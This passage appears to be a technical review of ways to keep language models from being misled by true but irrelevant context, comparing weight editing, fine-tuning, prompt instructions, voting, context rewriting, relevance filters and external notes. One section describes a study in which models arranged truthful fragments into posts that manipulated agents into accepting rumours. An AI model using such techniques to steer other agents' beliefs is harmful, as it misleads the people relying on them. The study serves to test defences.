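*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared more methods by applying up to 1,000 edits one after another. The table shows how scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed. "Little loss" means a score within 2 points of the unedited model's. PMET is a method closely related to MEMIT.

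| Method | Llama-2-7B: most edits with little loss | Llama-2-7B: score near zero | Mistral-7B: most edits with little loss | Mistral-7B: score near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | None | 10 edits | 10 | 50 edits |
| GRACE | None | 100 edits | Not tested | Not tested |
| ROME | 20 | 100 edits | 20 | 100 edits |
| MEMIT | 100 | 500 edits | 50 | 500 edits |
| PMET | 1,000 | Not reached | 10 | 20 edits |
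| MEND | 1,000 | Not reached | Not tested | Not tested |

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that the model no longer produces usable answers. One arithmetic problem illustrates the decline. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second and 30% fewer than that in its third, for a total of 366. Llama-2-7B answered correctly before editing, but answered 306 after 50 MEMIT edits and 9 after 50 ROME edits. After 10 KN edits, it kept repeating "in the English".

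The safe number of edits depends on the model as well as the method. PMET left Llama-2 intact after 1,000 edits, but it cut Mistral's score on a test of common sense from 70% to 38% after 10 edits and ruined the model after 20.

Some rows should be read with caution. GRACE stores new facts outside the original weights, so its early collapse is surprising and may reflect a faulty setup. Its arithmetic score of 88.6% after 20 edits must be a misprint, because the unedited model scored 14.4%. Li, Liu and colleagues list MEND among the methods that degrade the model, but their own figures for MEND contradict this.

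Researchers have concluded that larger models suffer less from editing, but the evidence is weak. In the Pythia family, 10 ROME edits left the 1-billion-weight model's MMLU score unchanged at 25% but lowered the 12-billion-weight model's score from 26% to 3%. Their finding that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly is also uncertain. For two editing methods, the edited Llama-2 chat model's scores are nearly identical to the edited base model's, so the researchers may have tested the base model twice.

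When the researchers pushed ROME, MEMIT and PMET to 10,000 successive edits, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

The earlier rough estimate was that models do not know some 700 of the 1,000 answers in *TruthTrap*. Inserting these one at a time with ROME or MEMIT would probably ruin a model before all of them were added. Inserting them all in one MEMIT step would be much safer, judging by the 10,000 facts that Meng and colleagues inserted in GPT-J, though Gu and colleagues found that performance on general tasks usually fell as batches grew. A developer who kept adding facts later would also be making successive edits again.

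Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to edits that change the weights too much and so overfit the new facts. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the changes that are largest relative to the original weights. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles a weight, so it would rank above a change from 1.00 to 1.05. They report that RECT greatly reduces the side effects while keeping over 94% of the editing performance.

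### Whether newer methods have moved the limit

AlphaEdit, the successor to MEMIT that Slocum and colleagues tested on complex false claims, restricts where an edit can act. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of facts to protect, the method looks for a change $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$\Delta K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

The protected keys then produce the same values as before the edit. The guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$, which come from a sample, and it holds for one layer at a time.

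In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether AlphaEdit's edits take hold. After 10,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions, Llama-2-7B gave the new answer 84% of the time with AlphaEdit and 49% with MEMIT. In GPT-J, MEMIT did better, with 97% to AlphaEdit's 90%. AlphaEdit therefore handles large numbers of edits better than MEMIT in some models but not others. These figures measure only the edited facts, so they do not show whether a model keeps general abilities such as arithmetic after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits.

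REPAIR, a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR*, avoids overwriting the original weights. It copies a matrix in one of the model's later layers and puts the edits into the copy. For each prompt $x$, it then calculates

$$\Delta_{\text{act}}(x) = \left\|A(x)\,(W' - W)\right\|$$

where $A(x)$ is the input to the matrix, $W$ is the original and $W'$ is the edited copy. The model uses the copy if the result exceeds a threshold, and the original otherwise. REPAIR also monitors which copies produce errors, deletes the worst one and retrains a replacement on the failed examples.

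REPAIR's developers give an example of the problem they wanted to solve. After an earlier method inserted 2006 as the launch year of an athletics competition, the model also answered "2006" when asked for the release date of the fifth season of a series called *Ruby*. The developers report that REPAIR improves editing accuracy by 10% to 30% on several models, but these are their own results, from tests of up to 1,000 edits. The models tested by Li, Liu and colleagues stopped producing output at 10,000 edits.

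Keeping the edits separate should limit the damage to unrelated prompts. It may help less with distraction, because the choice of matrix depends on the whole prompt. If a passage mentions Jamalzadeh but the question is about another writer, the name alone might push the score over the threshold. A test of REPAIR against misleading context would need to include such prompts.

### Effects on safety

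The safety evidence is older and less direct. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) found that a single edit with accurate but sensitive information could lead a model to give more unethical answers. The inserted text was a harmful answer, so the result does not show that inserting a neutral fact about a marriage would have the same effect.

Li, Liu and colleagues edited ordinary false facts into language models and concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. But after 20 ROME edits, four models lost only 0 to 3 points on tests of truthfulness and recognising toxic language. Neither test measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, which a developer would most need to check.

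### Later fine-tuning can erase the edits

A developer might combine the two remedies by editing in missing facts and fine-tuning the model to handle distractors. The order matters because fine-tuning often removes earlier edits, even when its training data is unrelated to them.

Cheng and colleagues edited four models, fine-tuned them on common-sense or multi-step factual questions, and checked the edits again, across 254 combinations of settings. The table shows how often three of the models, with 1,000 zsRE edits each, gave the new answer before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

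| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning preserved nearly all the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama-2. LoRA usually preserves a model's earlier abilities better than full fine-tuning, but it still removed many edits. The abstract puts the greatest loss on zsRE at about 25% of successful edits, but the drops in the table are often much larger. Fine-tuning on the multi-step factual questions removed more edits than fine-tuning on common sense. Distractor training also tends to use factual questions, so it could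 be among the more damaging kinds of fine-tuning.

AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions in which AlphaEdit stores its facts, because those directions do not affect the training loss. This explanation seems incomplete, since training changes weights to reduce the loss, and changing those directions would not reduce it. Another possibility is that fine-tuning alters earlier layers, so that the subject's name produces a different key and no longer retrieves the inserted value.

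That alternative would fit one of their more surprising results. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, so freezing the edited layers would not protect the inserted facts.

It is safer to fine-tune first and edit afterwards, but the edits could then undo some of the model's resistance to distractors by drawing too much attention to the edited subjects. The developer would need to repeat the distractor tests on the finished model, using prompts that mention those subjects but contain a question about something else.

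## How well do remedies that leave the weights unchanged work?

The most effective remedy measured on *TruthTrap* so far is to put the missing fact in the prompt. When Shafiei and colleagues added the explanation beside the misleading hint, average accuracy in English rose from 23% to 82%. Changes to the weights should be compared with this remedy when somebody can find the right document, and with instructions, votes and filters when nobody can.

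The order of the correct sentence and the distractor hardly matters when the distractor is true. In the *MisleadQA* tests, Wang and colleagues found that models chose the misleading answer 0.5% of the time with the correct sentence first and 1.4% with it second. When the distractor was false, the rates were 3.9% and 38.1%. A false distractor contradicts the correct sentence, unlike a true one about a different year.

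### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on school arithmetic in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems and inserted one sentence just before the question in each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's, which doesn't affect the answer that Jessica is 24.

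Templates produced 58,052 versions, which varied in topic, names and the size of the numbers. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the answers. These sentences are true within each story, but nobody chose them to point to a particular wrong answer.

The table shows the accuracy of Codex, an early OpenAI model, on a sample of 4,000 versions. "Vote" means *self-consistency*, in which the model writes 20 solutions and software takes the most common answer.

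| How the model solves the problem | No distractor | Distractor | Distractor and instruction | Distractor and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, after a worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Splitting the problem into smaller questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 93.4% |
| Writing a short program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Chain of thought, no example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 64.3% |

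With chain of thought and a worked example, the instruction recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy and the vote recovered about 70%. Part of the vote's benefit was unrelated to distractors. In the last row, voting raised accuracy on the original problems from 44% to 76%, so most of the gain in that row came from better arithmetic.

The model was also inconsistent, which the averages don't show. With chain of thought and a worked example, it solved every version of only 6% of the problems, where the versions differed in the added sentence. The instruction raised that share to 15%, and the vote raised it to 30%. On-topic sentences did more damage than off-topic ones (63.1% correct against 80.7%), so true but misleading context may be especially harmful, since it is always on topic.

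Replacing the worked example with one that contained an irrelevant sentence helped about as much as the instruction, raising accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary arithmetic problems by at most about a point. This is a small-scale version of training on distractors that changes only the prompt.

### Instructions have done less in newer tests

Later studies found smaller benefits from instructions. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference on MedDistractQA and changed accuracy by less than 3 points in *Breaking Focus*. On NoisyBench, a special prompt helped one of three models a great deal but barely helped the other two.

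*MisleadQA* gives the clearest result for true distractors. Telling models to answer only from applicable context cut the rate of misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9%. Accuracy also fell by 5 points when the prompt contained both the true distractor and the correct sentence, even though the models could have answered from the correct sentence.

That instruction prohibited the models from using their memory, so they could not follow it and still give the answers they had learned in training. A more useful instruction might be "If the context does not apply, answer from what you know." Testing it on the same questions would take very little effort.

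### A vote can confirm a shared mistake

Voting works when a model's errors are scattered. Suppose each answer has a probability $p$ of being "Germany" and is otherwise "Switzerland". If five answers are independent, "Germany" wins the vote with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

If a hint misleads each attempt independently with probability $p$, the chance that it misleads a majority of five attempts is 6% when $p$ is 0.2 but 68% when $p$ is 0.6. Voting therefore helps when the hint misleads the model only occasionally, but makes matters worse when it usually does. In the arithmetic problems, a distracted model can go wrong in many ways, and with chain of thought the right answer was among the 20 solutions 99.7% of the time. A *TruthTrap* hint, however, usually pushes every attempt towards the same option.

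Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested voting across several runs as a defence against misleading use of true statements. They used language models to arrange truthful fragments about real news events into social media posts that suggested a rumour without asserting it. One feed about a siege in a Sydney café gave a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages. Three of five runs concluded that there were 13 hostages, so that answer won the vote.

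Twelve of the fourteen models accepted such rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% both after a majority vote and after another model reviewed the posts and the five reports. All the voters had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

These rates come from posts that the researchers had optimised to mislead. For one event, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure, compared with 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. Accepting a rumour is also a slightly different error from answering a factual question wrongly, because it means going beyond the evidence.

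### Removing the distractor before the model answers

A model cannot follow a sentence it never sees. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes a method in which the model first rewrites its own prompt. If $x$ is the original context and $x'$ the rewritten one, the two steps are

$$x' \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P(x)), \qquad y \sim \mathrm{LLM}(x')$$

Here $P$ wraps the context in an instruction to keep only the useful parts, and $y$ is the final answer. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the method beat ordinary prompting on factual questions, arithmetic problems and long-form writing when the prompt contained opinions or irrelevant information. In an example from the original work, irrelevant facts about the towns of Saratoga or Sunnyvale changed models' answers about the birth of Sam Liccardo, an American politician.

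The method depends on the model recognising what to remove. The *MisleadQA* results allow a rough estimate of how well that would work. As noted earlier, the models recognised 62.4% of the mismatches but still gave the misleading answer in 20.3% of those cases. Suppose software had deleted every sentence that a model judged inapplicable. The models had answered all these questions correctly without context, so the deletion would have prevented those errors:

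$$27.7\% - 0.624 \times 20.3\% \approx 15.0\%$$

The first figure is the rate of misled answers on the questions used for this test. The calculation assumes that models recognise mismatches equally often whether or not they know the answer.

The filter would therefore cut misled answers by nearly half, about as much as the instruction did, without forcing the models to abstain. It should also rarely remove good context, because the models judged every correct sentence applicable. It would offer almost no protection against false statements, which they judged applicable 96% of the time.

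Much of the estimated gain would come from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which gave the misleading answer in 62% of the cases where it had judged the sentence inapplicable. The other five models did so in between 7% and 19% of such cases. Deleting the sentence prevents a model from following it after judging it inapplicable, as OLMo often did. On *TruthTrap*, however, even a perfect filter would only return the models to the 48% they scored without context.

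### Can a relevance filter catch the second wife?

Most search systems already do some filtering. A fast search finds candidate passages, then a slower model called a *reranker* processes the question and each passage together and ranks the passages by relevance. Software keeps the top few. Whether this removes the sentence about Margaret Egert depends on how the reranker measures relevance.

Many datasets for training or testing rerankers give credit to passages that seem related to the query but do not answer it. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), from a long-running series of search evaluations, describes a grade for such passages, and the sentence about the second marriage fits it exactly. *Rank1* (2025) criticises several datasets for giving credit for partial relevance. In one, a passage about architecture in 1989 counts as relevant to a query about the Eiffel Tower,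 apparently because the tower turned 100 that year.

A reranker trained to give credit for partial relevance will tend to place passages that are related to the question but don't answer it above random text. Amiraz and colleagues got their most distracting search results by reranking, and they also found that irrelevant passages near the top were more distracting than those lower down. But their averages cover only the irrelevant passages. A reranker also moves more of the right passages to the top, so it may still improve the final answers.

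Making the reranker reason before it scores passages does not necessarily help. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025), an ordinary reranker gave 11.4% of passages a middling score and 19.7% a very high one, while a version that reasoned first gave almost none a middling score and 29.0% a very high one. It had apparently moved the partly relevant passages into the top group, where no cut-off score could separate them from passages that answer the question. The reranker in *Rank1* instead treats partly relevant passages like irrelevant ones, which its developers consider more useful for answering questions.

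A filter can therefore catch a true statement about the right person but the wrong event if it checks whether the statement answers the question, rather than whether it shares the question's topic. In the Jamalzadeh example, it would check whether the sentence states which country his first wife came from. Hu and colleagues built a similar monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim and passes the result to the model. It improved the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

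Such a strict test can also reject useful text. If one passage names Josephine as the first wife and another says Josephine was Swiss, neither answers the question by itself. A filter that checks each passage separately might delete both.

### Keeping corrections as notes

The notes method is a direct alternative to fact editing. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) store each correction as a sentence in a notebook outside the model. For each question, their system, EREN, retrieves the five most similar notes and prompts the model to judge whether they contain the answer. If they do, the model answers from the notes. Otherwise, it answers without them, using its stored knowledge.

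Chen and colleagues tested the system with 1,024 altered facts, added one after another. In the table, "other answers unchanged" covers questions about similar subjects and questions about other facts about the same subject.

| Method | Uses the new fact | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 17.2% | 7.3% |
| Notes in the prompt, one step | 98.4% | 24.5% |
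| EREN | 96.9% | 96.8% |

The comparison puts the methods that change weights at a disadvantage. Long series of separate edits are known to ruin models, ROME ran on the older GPT-2 XL, and the researchers left out MEMIT because it inserts facts in one batch. The last two rows are more comparable because both methods put notes in the prompt of the same model, FLAN-T5-XL. The separate relevance check accounts for nearly all of the difference between them.

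When a question was about the same subject as a note but a different fact, EREN left 95.9% of answers unchanged, compared with 25.1% for the one-step version. This is the experiment's closest test of the case of the second wife. But the notes and questions involved different kinds of fact, such as who the US president is and where the president lives. First and second wives, like minimum wages in 1997 and 1998, differ only in a detail, and the *MisleadQA* models missed more than a third of such mismatches.

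EREN was also weaker when an answer required several notes, with a success rate of at most 70.7%. It checks only its own notes for relevance. If a user pasted in the sentence about Margaret Egert, a note about Josephine would appear beside it in the prompt, much as in the combined condition of *TruthTrap*. The developer could run the pasted text through the same check.

### Written reasoning remains largely untested on true distractors

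The other remedy that Shafiei and colleagues did not test is chain-of-thought prompting. Tests on related distractors give little reason to expect that it would be enough. One irrelevant sentence cut Codex's accuracy from 95% to 72% even though the model was writing out its reasoning, and on NoisyBench longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when distractors were present.

Hu and colleagues ran the closest test on true statements, and report that models continued to accept unsupported rumours under the reasoning prompts they tried. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), added cues that were misleading but not necessarily true often steered three reasoning models, including GPT-5.4, towards a wrong option. Cues that gave the wrong answer were more effective than cues that offered evidence for it.

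Neither study establishes how reasoning affects a question like the one about Jamalzadeh, where a model could detect that the sentence doesn't specify which marriage came first. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it and left reasoning models for later work. Repeating their test with reasoning switched on would be a simple way to find out, and should come before anyone trains a model to handle such questions.

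### Comparing the costs

Remedies that leave the weights alone usually cost more for each question, while fine-tuning and editing cost more in advance.

| Remedy | Extra work per question | How to undo it | Access to weights | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A few more words to read | Delete it | No | Unneeded abstentions |
| Vote of 20 | 19 more answers | Stop voting | No | Can reinforce a shared error |
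| System 2 Attention | Rewriting the context | Skip the step | No | May delete useful text |
| Relevance filter | A judgment on each passage | Switch it off | No | May delete useful text |
| Notes (EREN) | A search and a relevance check | Delete the note | No | The model follows wrong notes too |
| Fine-tuning | Usually none | Remove the adapter or restore a saved copy | Yes, or a provider's training service | Forgetting |
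| Weight editing | Usually none | Restore a saved copy | Yes | Damage to related facts |

System 2 Attention can be much slower than a filter. To shorten a 1,000-word context to 800 words, the model has to write out all 800 before it starts on a one-word answer. A filter only has to write "keep" or "drop" for each passage. Some fine-tuned models also do extra work, since methods such as RW-Steering train the model to comment on each passage before it answers.

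If training costs $F$ and another remedy adds a cost $c$ to each question, training becomes cheaper after $F/c$ questions. Suppose that training, including the tests for side effects, costs as much as 100,000 ordinary answers. Training would become cheaper than a vote among 20 answers, which adds the cost of 19 answers to each question, after about 5,300 questions, and cheaper than a filter that adds half the cost of an answer after 200,000 questions.

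Faulty fine-tuning or weight editing can change answers to any prompt, while a faulty filter can spoil only answers to prompts that contain context. The developer can also inspect what the filter deleted.
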